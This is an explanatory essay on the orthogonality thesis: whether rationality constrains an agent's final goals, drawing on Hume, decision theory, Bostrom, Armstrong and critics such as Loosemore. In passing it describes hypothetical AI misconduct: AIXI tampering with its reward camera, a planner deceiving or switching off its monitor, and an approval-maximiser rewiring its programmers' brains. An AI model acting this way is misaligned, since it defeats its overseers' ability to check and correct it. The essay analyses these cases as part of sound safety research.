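# Can instrumental and epistemic rationality be separated from an agent's final goals?

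## The question and the terms it is asked in

Instrumental rationality is the skill of choosing means that suit one's ends, given what one believes. Epistemic rationality is the practice of forming and revising beliefs as the evidence warrants. Neither definition refers to what the ends are. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century over whether reason can judge ends as well as means. People who study artificial intelligence have taken up the question because an artificial agent's ends need not resemble those of any human. Some hold that an agent could be fully rational in both senses and still pursue any end. Others hold that a fully rational agent would have to work out what its ends are and why it has them, and would arrive at something close to human values.

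The usual test case is a machine that wants only paperclips. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the example to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, later listed it with two others: an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that calculates digits of pi forever. Suppose that the paperclip machine forecasts better than any scientist, plans better than any general, and has no false beliefs about paperclips. It may reason flawlessly and merely want something that no human wants, or wanting only paperclips may itself be a failure of reason. Which description is right depends partly on facts about minds and partly on what the word "rational" means.

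### Ends, means and beliefs

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach a final goal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin because he expects it to cure her, and if he expected it to kill her, he would try just as hard to keep it from her. His wish that she live does not depend on a further prediction in the same way.

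Yudkowsky concedes that this first definition fails in some cases. If saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the brother would let her die, but nobody would conclude that her life had mattered to him only as a means. An agent can value a thing for its own sake and still give it up for something it values more, so a final goal need not be an overriding one. The paperclip machine's final goal is paperclips. Steel, electricity and its own continued operation are instrumental goals, and it would give up any of them if it learned that they did not lead to paperclips.

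Bostrom describes instrumental rationality as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. This includes a good deal of forecasting, which it helps to treat separately, as the philosopher Thomas Kelly does in his definition of epistemic rationality. He says a person shows epistemic rationality when she believes what her evidence strongly supports and refrains from believing what it makes improbable (reproduced in a Harvard course handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, 2011).

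People can fail in either respect without failing in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) recounts a case from the philosopher John Broome, in which a man knows that his hotel is on fire, knows that the window is the only way out, and intends to live, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. His beliefs are true, and his failure is purely instrumental. The same entry describes a driver who intends to reach Memphis, wrongly believes that he must stay on a certain road to get there, and stays on it. His choice fits his goal and his belief, and only the belief is wrong. The paperclip machine has neither fault by stipulation.

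So if anything is wrong with the machine's reason, the fault must lie in its goal. Substantive rationality is the stronger notion that allows for such a fault, because it holds that some final goals are irrational to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that "what would it be rational to do?" can express: what would make an agent's attitudes and actions fit with one another, and what the agent has reason to do. Suppose a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will start it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes fit together perfectly. On a desire-based theory, which ties an agent's reasons to its strongest desires, he also ought to intend it. On a value-based theory, which ties them to what is worth pursuing whatever anyone desires, he presumably ought not. The paperclip machine is in the same position. On both theories,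 it can be coherent, but they differ on whether it has reason to do what it does.

Bostrom framed his claim in terms of intelligence because some philosophers use "rationality" for a "normatively thicker" concept than the one he needed. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that defining intelligence to exclude paperclip-making would not make a paperclip-making machine any less powerful. That is correct, so part of the dispute is about vocabulary. But whether an agent with such a goal would have to predict or plan worse than an agent with a better one is an important question of fact.

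### Hume's remark

The modern dispute begins with David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and never opposes a passion in directing the will. On his account, reason traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to a person who is indifferent to both.

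From there he argued that a passion such as anger or thirst cannot be false, because unlike a belief it does not represent anything. We can call a passion unreasonable only because of a false judgment that accompanies it, either about what exists or about which means will achieve the end. Without such a mistake, we have no rational grounds for approving or condemning the passion. Hume concluded that it would not be unreasonable to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease, or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good. The paperclip machine meets this standard, since it is not mistaken about what exists or what causes what.

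Many philosophers call the view that reason judges only means "Humean", but Hume may not have thought that reason judges even means. He added that when a passion rests on a false judgment, the judgment is unreasonable but the passion, strictly speaking, is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several scholars therefore read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether. On that reading, the man singing on the windowsill is not unreasonable either, because he believes nothing false. Other scholars dispute the reading. The question of arbitrary goals depends more on a distinction in *Hume's Reasons* (2007), which finds two theses in the doctrine that reason is the slave of the passions. The causal thesis is that reason cannot produce action without a passion's help. The evaluative thesis is that it is improper to assess actions as reasonable or unreasonable. The causal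 thesis does not entail the evaluative one, since a person could accept that no belief ever moves anyone by itself and still think that some desires are irrational.

### The formula for expected utility

Decision theory gives Hume's division a mathematical form. Let *a* be an action open to the agent and *o* a possible outcome. The expected utility of the action is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

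P(*o* | *a*) is the agent's probability that outcome *o* will follow if it does *a*. The utility function *u* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. The agent calculates the EU of every available action and takes the one with the highest EU.

Beliefs enter the formula only through P, so epistemic rationality requires that the probabilities in P match the evidence. The final goal enters only through *u*. Instrumental rationality governs the remaining step, in which the agent weighs the outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Substantive rationality, if there is such a thing, would constrain the content of *u*, but the formula includes no such constraint. In Yudkowsky's essay, the sister survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. If her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, giving her the drug has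 an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, so the brother gives it to her.

To see what happens when only the goal changes, suppose a player must choose between two moves in a game without draws. Move A wins with probability 0.9 and move B with probability 0.2. One player wants to win, and another wants to lose against an opponent who doesn't know this and plays to win as usual.

| | Move A | Move B |
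|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning under the ordinary rules | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility if the player wants to win | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility if the player wants to lose | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The first player picks A and the second picks B. They agree on every forecast and search the same two moves by the same procedure, and reversing *u* turns one player into the other. The condition about the opponent matters because the probabilities would change if the opponent also began playing to lose. That would be a new fact about the world, and both players would have to take account of it.

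The formula maps actions directly to outcomes, so it contains no instrumental goals. Yudkowsky points out that they reappear once an agent plans through intermediate steps. If some state reliably leads to the outcome it wants, the agent can save effort by aiming at that state first. This works only as long as the state still leads to the outcome. Someone who needs to get into his car to buy chocolate will not tear the door off with a steam shovel, because the wrecked car would not get him to the chocolate. Instrumental goals are in this sense a by-product of beliefs about causes, and a paperclip machine needs no separate desire for electricity to keep its factories running.

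Writing P and *u* as two functions assumes that rationality and goals are separable rather than proving it. The formula does show that one can describe a separated agent without contradiction, but brains and trained networks need not work that way. Yudkowsky himself says that using the formula is an inefficient way to reach decisions, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, and that the human mind keeps its ends and means in a "mishmash". An agent with limited time must also choose what to find out, and it may well choose based on what it wants, in which case its goal affects P. The formula also presupposes that *u* already has a value for every outcome. Somebody has to define what counts as a paperclip, and defining human values is much harder if, as defenders of the complexity of value maintain, no short rule captures what people care about.

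### Four claims

"Rationality and goals are separable" can mean at least four things.

- The possibility claim: for nearly any final goal, a highly rational agent with that goal could exist.
- The normative claim: rationality gives no ground for criticising a final goal by its content.
- The structural claim: within one agent, the parts that know and plan can be told apart from the part that sets the goal.
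- The tendency claim: in the minds that evolution or training actually produces, goals vary independently of ability.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about possibility: an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal. Arbital states it as the existence of at least one agent of the required kind somewhere in the whole space of possible designs. A particular design that cannot hold a particular goal is therefore not a counterexample. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that such agents would be easy to build. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a version with more physical content, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe as well as in theory.

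Neither the possibility claim nor the normative claim implies the other. The madman with the button could exist and plan superbly, yet have an irrational goal. And if some law of nature kept every very capable mind from caring only about paperclips, it would not follow that caring only about paperclips is unreasonable. The structural claim could hold without the tendency claim if every artificial mind had a distinct component for its goal but every developer put the same goal in it. The tendency claim could also hold without the normative one, because goals might vary freely at every level of ability and many of them might still be irrational.

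The structural claim can also be false while the possibility claim is true. A mind might make paperclips brilliantly even if its goal shaped everything it noticed and inferred, so that no separate part of it held the goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an "absolute separation" of intelligence from values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If that is true of organisms, it counts against the structural claim for them, and perhaps against the tendency claim, but not against the possibility claim, which concerns designs that evolution never produced.

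*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the opposite mistake, moving from what could exist to what probably will. It argues that readers take an argument that something is merely possible as showing that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, or that dangerous goals are nearly certain. The name encourages this, since many people hear "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". The post cites a sentence of Tarsney's as an example of the ambiguity. Tarsney describes the thesis as the absence of any "intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, but then explains it by saying that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal, which is a much weaker claim.

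The author also polled forum readers on what the thesis implies. In one poll, 14 of 16 chose the answer that there is no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. We can't tell from these polls how common the mistake is, because the samples are tiny and, as one respondent objected, "no relationship" might mean only that neither strictly implies the other. But the term's apparent meaning shifted so much with the wording of the question that it is a poor guide to which claim someone is defending.

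## The view that reasoning can serve any final goal

Bostrom opens his case for the orthogonality thesis by arguing that human experience is a poor guide to what other minds could want. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains have nearly the same architecture, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An intelligent alien would differ from us much more, though as a product of evolution it would probably still care about things like food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these.

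This only removes a reason to doubt the thesis. Bostrom's argument for it is brief. He takes intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, and he holds that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. He concludes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an agent could exist with nearly any combination of the two.

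### The exceptions

Bostrom allows that some combinations of intelligence and final goals may be impossible. Complex goals take up memory, so a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold them. To have a goal, an agent must also connect it to the process that makes its decisions, which takes computing power and perhaps intelligence. A thermostat with a treatise on ethics stored in its chip would not have ethical goals, because the treatise would not affect when it turned on the heating. Other combinations may be possible but not last, since a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

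Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent might want to prove a sentence that the more intelligent being it could become would be unable to prove (that being's Gödel statement). Becoming more intelligent would then defeat the goal. Other goals are too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

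He allows impossible goals. For example, an agent could try to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It would soon see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. Arbital, however, excludes goals that dictate the agent's reasons as well as its results, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

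These exceptions all concern what an agent must be like to pursue a given goal. None of them rules out a goal for being pointless or cruel, so they don't support the view that a clever enough machine would give up the goal of making paperclips. If human values are as complex as many people believe, the memory exception even makes them harder for a simple mind to hold than that goal.

### Why the thesis is about intelligence

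Bostrom avoids several disputes about rationality by using the word "intelligence" instead. Derek Parfit thought it irrational to be indifferent to pain that will come on a future Tuesday while caring about all other pain. Bostrom takes no position on this, because an agent with that indifference could still plan impeccably. Likewise, even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and act on, an agent might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be excellent at prediction and planning. Bostrom wants to know what different kinds of system would do, whether or not philosophers would call them rational.

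This is a sensible choice for his purpose, but it leaves part of the question open. If there are moral facts, and the evidence supports believing them, then a machine that never believes them falls short in epistemic rationality as well as in morals. Bostrom's reply would support the claim that such a machine could be superintelligent, but not that it could be fully epistemically rational.

### If Hume is wrong about motivation

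Hume's view that belief alone cannot move anyone to act would block a natural objection to the thesis. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, for instance about what is good, and that these beliefs would necessarily motivate it. If Hume is right, a machine could have these beliefs and still make paperclips. Bostrom accepts this support but argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong, in any of three ways.

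An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. A machine could come to believe that suffering is bad and be moved a little to prevent it, but make paperclips anyway because its desire for paperclips was always stronger. This is possible only if other desires can outweigh the motive that a moral belief supplies. Most people who have acted against their conscience would agree that they can, but someone who thinks that full moral understanding settles what an agent does would not. The machine would also no longer want only paperclips, although it would act almost as if it did.

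High intelligence also might not bring the motivating beliefs. A machine that studied people closely could predict which acts they would call wrong without itself believing that anything is wrong. Moral beliefs of its own would then add nothing to its forecasts of human behaviour. This is plausible as long as the machine needs beliefs only for prediction and planning, but a moral realist will answer that it has missed some truths.

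The third possibility is that a superintelligence might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires. A theory about how beliefs motivate would then not apply to it. Bostrom adds the condition that someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. This condition is close to what he is trying to establish, so the possibility shows only that the thesis does not require a human-like psychology. It also moves away from the original question, since it is unclear what epistemic rationality would be in a system without beliefs.

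### From answering a question to acting on the answer

Bostrom asserts that planning can serve any goal, while Yudkowsky offers an argument for it. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's short version, in which means-end reasoning can find the means to "a free choice of end". Caplan agrees that artificial intelligences are not automatically nice but finds the rest too full of jargon to judge. An Arbital entry that Yudkowsky edited with others illustrates the idea with a story in which aliens credibly offer a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and we would not forget to grow food in the meantime.

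The argument from there has five steps.

1. How many paperclips would result from a given plan is a question of fact. The answer does not depend on whether anyone wants paperclips.
2. Which plan would result in a great many paperclips is also a question of fact, though one that takes a search to answer. The aliens' offer gives people a reason to search, but it does not make the search any easier.
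3. A sufficiently intelligent system could therefore answer both questions, whatever its own goal was.
4. Someone could connect such a system to machinery that carries out the plan it finds.
5. The whole system would then behave as a paperclip maximiser, with all the skill that went into the answers.

This is the expected-utility formula again, applied to whole plans instead of single actions, with the number of paperclips as *u*. A different *u* gives an agent with a different goal, but the search procedure can stay the same, as it did for the two players who wanted to win and to lose.

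The step from facts about paperclips to facts about plans is hard to dispute when the goal is a measurable physical result. Some goals are intractable, such as Arbital's example of making a certain cryptographic code, computed from the quantum state of the universe, come out as zero as often as possible. We couldn't do that however much we were paid. But making paperclips is tractable, and anyone who denies that a superintelligence could work out how to do it has to say that it would not know some ordinary facts about steel and factories.

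A system that answers hard questions has to decide which experiments to run and which plans to examine first, and Arbital concedes that these decisions seem to need some ranking of better and worse. The proposed solution is to take the ranking from the system's goal. A paperclip machine with no curiosity of its own would then have a reason to study physics if doing so would help it make more paperclips. A critic might still expect it to neglect physics and lose out to a more curious rival, but if the critic can see that physics would help, a machine at least as good at planning can see it too. This answers the objection that narrow goals lead to narrow research, but it does not show that the machine's beliefs would be independent of its goal.

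A different problem with connecting the answers to machinery is that a system can know an answer without giving it. A superintelligence that cared about people might refuse to say how to turn them into paperclips, or might lie. So the argument does not show that engineers could extract a paperclip plan from any superintelligence. But the possibility claim requires only one design in which the part that finds the plan is connected to the part that acts.

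A philosopher is most likely to object to the last step. A calculator does not want correct sums, so perhaps the combined system doesn't want paperclips either. Arbital's preferred account comes close to this description, since it holds that a paperclip maximiser consists entirely of answers to factual questions. On that account, when the machine takes people apart for their atoms, it does not disagree with them about the value of human life, because it computes nothing about value. This makes it easier to believe that such a machine could exist, but harder to insist that it is rational in the sense some philosophers intend, which requires an agent to take something to be a reason for what it does. The argument strongly supports the claim that something could plan superbly for an arbitrary result, but whether it would count as a rational agent with a final goal depends on what having a goal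 requires.

Arbital also considers whether the case for orthogonality proves too much. One older argument for orthogonality relies on the number of possible minds. If a million bits describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 such descriptions, so a claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be false. But one could argue in the same way for a brilliant mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter on Arbital pointed out that there are infinitely many integers, yet none has two different prime factorisations. Yudkowsky replied that the argument from numbers was only meant to weaken the intuition that an AI must want some particular thing, and that the later arguments are stronger.

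The question-answering argument does withstand the comparison, because a mind can prefer paperclips to people without being wrong about either. A mind that thinks 2 + 2 = 5, by contrast, will miscount its paperclips, and its plans will go wrong.

### Arbitrary goals in theory

Armstrong first considers whether agents with arbitrary goals can exist, in theory and then in our universe. He then argues that if humans can build a human-level artificial intelligence, they can build one with any of an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly. He loosely defines an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, then ice cream is among its goals.

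His main theoretical example is AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI receives a stream of observations, together with a number called the reward, and it considers every computer program that could be producing that stream. In simplified form, it scores each policy π as

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) · R(π, *q*), summed over every program *q* that fits its observations so far.

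Here ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, so shorter explanations of the world get more weight. R(π, *q*) is the total reward AIXI would receive by following π if *q* correctly described its surroundings. AIXI follows the policy with the highest V. No real computer could calculate V exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method for telling which will finish running.

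In an early draft, Armstrong wrote that AIXI works for any utility function. A commenter objected that AIXI maximises only what arrives through its reward channel. Armstrong accepted the correction, and the published paper claims only that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal.

Suppose that a camera counts paperclips and sends AIXI a reward for each one. Because the formula includes the reward but not the paperclips, AIXI would tamper with the camera if doing so gave it a higher total reward. Its designers cannot simply replace the reward R with the true number of paperclips, because the programs in the sum may describe the world in any terms, such as atoms or patterns of pixels, and there is no fixed place in them to look for a paperclip. Arbital makes the same point about AIXI-tl, a computable variant that would be hard to give the goal of creating diamonds.

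AIXI is a counterexample to the view that every possible superintelligence must come to value human welfare, since nothing it learns will make it maximise anything except reward. But it does not show that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal about the world beyond its senses. Humans are better evidence that goals of this kind are possible at all, since people save money for grandchildren whose lives they will never see.

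Armstrong describes another theoretical agent that avoids some of the difficulty. He imagines a vast computer outside the universe that uses the laws of physics to forecast the future. It advises an obedient agent that is inside the universe and has some measurable goal. Because the computer predicts the world itself, it could in principle search its forecasts for paperclips. Someone would still have to say how to measure them, and Armstrong sets that problem aside in a footnote.

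Neither AIXI nor the computer outside the universe could be built. To extend the argument to physically possible minds, Armstrong supposes that an AIXI-like being with some goal G designs an efficient agent, small enough to run in our universe, to pursue G. If the designer can succeed, such an agent can exist. But the thought experiment does not show that the designer would succeed. Someone who believes that no efficient physical mind could have goal G will predict that the designer fails.

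The thought experiment shows what someone who denies this view must accept. They must hold that, for some goal G, a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources could not design an efficient agent to pursue G, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. They must also hold that the society could not achieve G by its own efforts, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

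Armstrong is right that people will work with great skill at almost anything if they have a reason to, but in most such cases the reason is something else they want. The aliens' customers make paperclips for money, so paperclips are only an instrumental goal for them. By Armstrong's loose test, the society as a whole has paperclips as its goal because it produces them from any starting position. Someone with a stricter notion of a final goal will say that the example shows only the undisputed point that reasoning can serve any instrumental goal.

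### Agents that people could build

Armstrong only briefly considers human-level machines with an explicit utility function, since a programmer could replace one function with another. Neural networks and human beings do not work like that, so he looks for arguments that cover them too. If engineers could copy a human brain into a computer, they could reproduce any goal a human has had, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. They could then make those goals more extreme, for example by rewarding the saint for ever more saintly behaviour. They might even take a charity worker devoted to saving distant lives and redirect that devotion to paperclips, though Armstrong admits this is more speculative.

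Armstrong also proposes a design based on a person with a gun to his head. The victim's final goal is to avoid being shot, but he will use all his intelligence to do whatever the gunman demands. Armstrong suggests combining gunman and victim in one program. A monitor checks progress toward some goal G and punishes a human-level planner whenever progress slows. The monitor can be simple, and the planner keeps its full ability.

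However, the planner still wants only to avoid punishment, so it would have reason to deceive the monitor or switch it off if it found a way, just as AIXI would have reason to tamper with the camera. Armstrong expects a humanlike planner to adopt the imposed goal as its own before long, as some hostages come to side with their captors. A planner that was not humanlike might never do this. The proposal is convincing for goals that a simple device can measure reliably, but much less so for other goals.

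He claims only that high intelligence by itself constrains an agent's possible goals extremely little. He acknowledges that these arguments do not prove that people could build an agent with any given goal.

He considers the thesis most vulnerable for superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to come from some process of design or self-improvement, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. He distinguishes two ways this could happen. Under what he calls incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. Under convergence, all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals.

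Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, and Armstrong grants that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness than against convergence. Convergence is what people usually have in mind when they say that a very intelligent machine would discover the right morality. It would have to happen even when designers expected it and did everything they could to prevent it. Designers with immoral goals, for example, would have to fail every time they tried to build a machine that ignored morality. Armstrong also points out that unreliable engineering does not favour convergence, since accidents could just as easily give machines a wider range of goals.

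He then gives a version of the question-answering argument that uses two machines. An oracle here is a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level machine with goal G, which would ask the oracle what would follow from each of its options and choose the best. Armstrong concludes that the pair would be a superintelligence with goal G, so denying the thesis means denying that oracles are possible. But a human-level machine can ask only about options it has thought of, and it might overlook a plan that a superintelligence would find. The pair would plan at a superhuman level only if the oracle also proposed the plans.

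A commenter on the draft suggested how advanced minds might still converge on one goal. A mind may need philosophical ability, meaning skill at solving confusing problems that nobody can easily formalise, to improve itself beyond a certain point, and the same ability may reliably lead it to decide that some particular goal is the right one. Every sufficiently advanced mind would then share that goal. Armstrong replied that nobody knows enough about philosophical reasoning to rule this out or to call it likely, and that he meant to show only that convergence is very improbable. The commenter thought even this too strong, because choosing a decision procedure and choosing a goal both involve asking what one ought to do, and minds that reason philosophically about one tend to do so about the other. The commenter inferred that correlation from a small sample, the few kinds of mind that people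 can observe or reason about clearly, including humans, animals and the narrow AI systems of the time. Still, the objection identifies a gap in Armstrong's argument about determined designers, which assumes that they could make a machine cleverer without also making it reconsider its goal.

### Whether an arbitrary goal costs anything

Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one, because an agent with a strange goal might be possible but always somewhat worse at planning than an agent with a better goal. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively. The strong form is that such an agent also need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that pursuing paperclips is no harder for it than the problem of making them. The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could keep pursuing paperclips only if it lacked the intelligence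 to see that they were pointless.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gave the thesis a probability of 99%. A commenter he addresses as Paul, evidently the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, thought this was far too high if the thesis covers efficiency. In his view, the only robust argument for orthogonality concerns agents with unlimited computing power, and it does not show that a limited agent could pursue an arbitrary goal without losing efficiency. Systems that only want to spread their own influence might have an advantage, because they would not have to work to keep all their internal processes directed at some other goal. A system with a more complex goal might also have to use more of its memory and internal communication to keep its behaviour directed at that goal.

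Christiano did not expect a small loss of efficiency to have large effects. In his toy model, two projects compete and the more productive one wins. Each project's productivity varies randomly on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. A 5% handicap changes one project's log productivity by ln 0.95, or about −0.05, while the gap between the two projects has a standard deviation of √2 · ln 2, or about 0.98, so the handicapped project still wins about 48% of the time. Its chances get worse if the competition lasts long enough for luck to average out.

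He also thought that if orthogonality failed, human values were much more likely than paperclip-making to be ruled out as final goals. For example, if efficient minds can have only simple goals, or only goals about their own sensory inputs, then the thesis is false and such minds cannot have human values. Most people who doubt the thesis hope instead that intelligence favours good goals.

### What does not follow from the thesis

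Even the strong form of the thesis does not imply that arbitrary goals are likely. Armstrong notes that the first advanced machines will come from particular teams using particular methods, and that these will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. In his draft, he expected the thesis to have largely "collapsed" by the time anyone was about to build a superintelligence, meaning that people would by then know roughly which goals to expect. Finding out which goals trained models acquire requires evidence about training.

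Bostrom also warns that the thesis does not make it easy to give a machine the goal one wants, whether that goal is arbitrary or respects human interests. He believes it would be easier to build a machine that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values, but this is a separate claim about engineering. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney likewise treats the difficulty of giving machines the right goals as an additional premise in the argument for catastrophic risk, and is unsure whether it is true.

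Arbital also presents the thesis as a description of which minds are possible, which is compatible with some goals being objectively better justified than others. If a machine whose final goal was to make paperclips rewrote its own code, it would choose the new code by how many paperclips would result, without considering whether making them was justified. Someone watching could learn a good deal about how to make paperclips without learning anything about whether they are worth making.

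## The view that a rational agent must work out what its goal means

A machine cannot rank plans by how many paperclips they would produce until something settles what counts as a paperclip. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue from this requirement that an agent intelligent enough to settle such questions well would find out what people want paperclips for and end up pursuing that. They try to show that ordinary skill at forming beliefs and choosing means would lead the agent to human values, so they do not need to claim that any goal is irrational in itself.

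Put in steps, the argument is this:

1. An agent that pursues a goal well must be able to tell which outcomes would achieve it.
2. A goal stated in words, such as "make people happy" or "make paperclips", leaves many outcomes undecided.
3. To decide them, the agent has to work out what the people who gave it the goal meant.
4. Human goals depend on one another, so understanding what people meant by one of them requires understanding most of what they care about.
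5. Once the agent understands its goal in this way, it pursues the goal as it now understands it.
6. A fully rational agent with a goal from humans therefore takes on human values in all their complexity.

Steps 1 to 4 describe what the agent has to know, and step 5 describes what it will then want. Three writers have defended versions of the argument, and they give quite different reasons for expecting an agent that knows the first four steps to want what the fifth describes.

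### Goals too vague to pursue

Alexander Kruel, writing on the discussion forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked how a computer could beat people at chess without having checkmate as its final goal. A chess program needs a test of winning to choose its moves, and it would need the same test to tell whether a change to its own code was an improvement. Kruel doubted that a machine would work at all if its goal were too vague for it to tell success from failure. He thought this helped explain why mathematics was harder to automate than chess, since the rules of chess define a win but nobody has defined what it would take to be better at mathematics than Terence Tao.

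Kruel also found it unlikely that engineers would manage to specify everything a machine needs to improve itself, protect itself and overpower humanity, but not the task they built it for, as happens in stories of AI catastrophe. He compared this to a driverless car that is excellent at surviving crashes and yet somehow runs over as many people as possible.

One reply is that people win at chess without having checkmate as a final goal, so being good at a task does not require wanting to succeed at it for its own sake. Another is that self-protection would usually be an instrumental goal, so a machine with a definite final goal needs no separate instructions to protect itself.

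The bigger problem is that an exact goal can still be the wrong one. A function could count pieces of steel wire of a certain length, bent into a certain shape. It would return a number for every outcome, and a machine could use it both to compare plans and to test changes to its code. The English word "paperclip" is vague, but this machine doesn't use the word. Step 2 may therefore be false of goals as a machine represents them, although it is true of goals as people state them.

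### A goal that contradicts what the machine knows

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, starts from a scenario by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Loosemore finds such stories incoherent because the machine understands the world well enough that nobody can stop it, yet concludes that being good to people means doing something violently against their will. He argues that we would question the sanity of a person who reasoned this way, and he sees no reason to call a machine that does so superintelligent.

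He takes a similar view of an older dispute between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal depended on a neural network trained to recognise smiling human faces. The network might also classify a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smile, and a powerful enough AI could then fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard objected that this assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

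According to Loosemore, these stories assume a machine that stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and follows what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Once such a machine reaches a conclusion, no evidence of faulty reasoning can make it reconsider. But a superintelligence, he argues, would know that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts may not correspond to anything clear in the world, its probabilities may be wrong, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short. If its programmers protest that they never meant the drip, that is strong evidence of a mistake. A machine that knew all this and carried on anyway would contain a contradiction.

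Loosemore expects such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself, becoming more like a human mind. In his account, many weak constraints together determine what a human mind thinks and does, and no single statement of a goal can override the rest. In a later exchange on LessWrong, he gave the example of a machine whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planning mechanism concludes with certainty that it should use a flamethrower, although the machine knows that this would leave only smears of charcoal and can hear the people in the kitchen protesting.

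A machine that uses the flamethrower has clearly gone wrong by its own standard, because its goal was to pick strawberries and it will have none. The drip does achieve the machine's goal if that goal is a high level of dopamine in human brains. The programmers' protest shows that they wrote down the wrong goal, and the machine can agree without having any false belief or any plan that defeats its own purpose. Knowing that it is fallible gives it a reason to double-check its forecasts of dopamine levels, but no reason to stop pursuing dopamine unless it also wants its goal to match what the programmers intended.

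The prediction that the machine would redesign itself has the same gap. The machine would use its existing goal to choose the new design, just as a paperclip machine would when rewriting its own code. A design that gave weight to people's objections would probably produce less dopamine.

Programmers might try to close the gap with code that checks the machine's goal against what they say they intended. Yudkowsky thought this was an extremely good idea but not enough, because a machine that maximised its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. That depends on how the check is designed. If the machine may do nothing until its programmers, with their brains unaltered, agree, then rewiring them breaks the rule. If their approval is only a quantity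 to maximise, rewiring them is an effective way to get more of it.

### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an essay with this title in reply to arguments like Kruel's and Loosemore's. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes its central passage, in which programmers write a goal into an early version of a machine before they fully understand human values. The machine later becomes intelligent enough to understand those values completely, but the programmers' imperfect understanding still determines what it does.

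Bensinger argues that programmers can't simply tell the early version to replace its goal with a friendly one once it is clever enough to know what "friendly" means. They would have to write this instruction in code too, he says, and nothing in the machine already understands what they mean by it.

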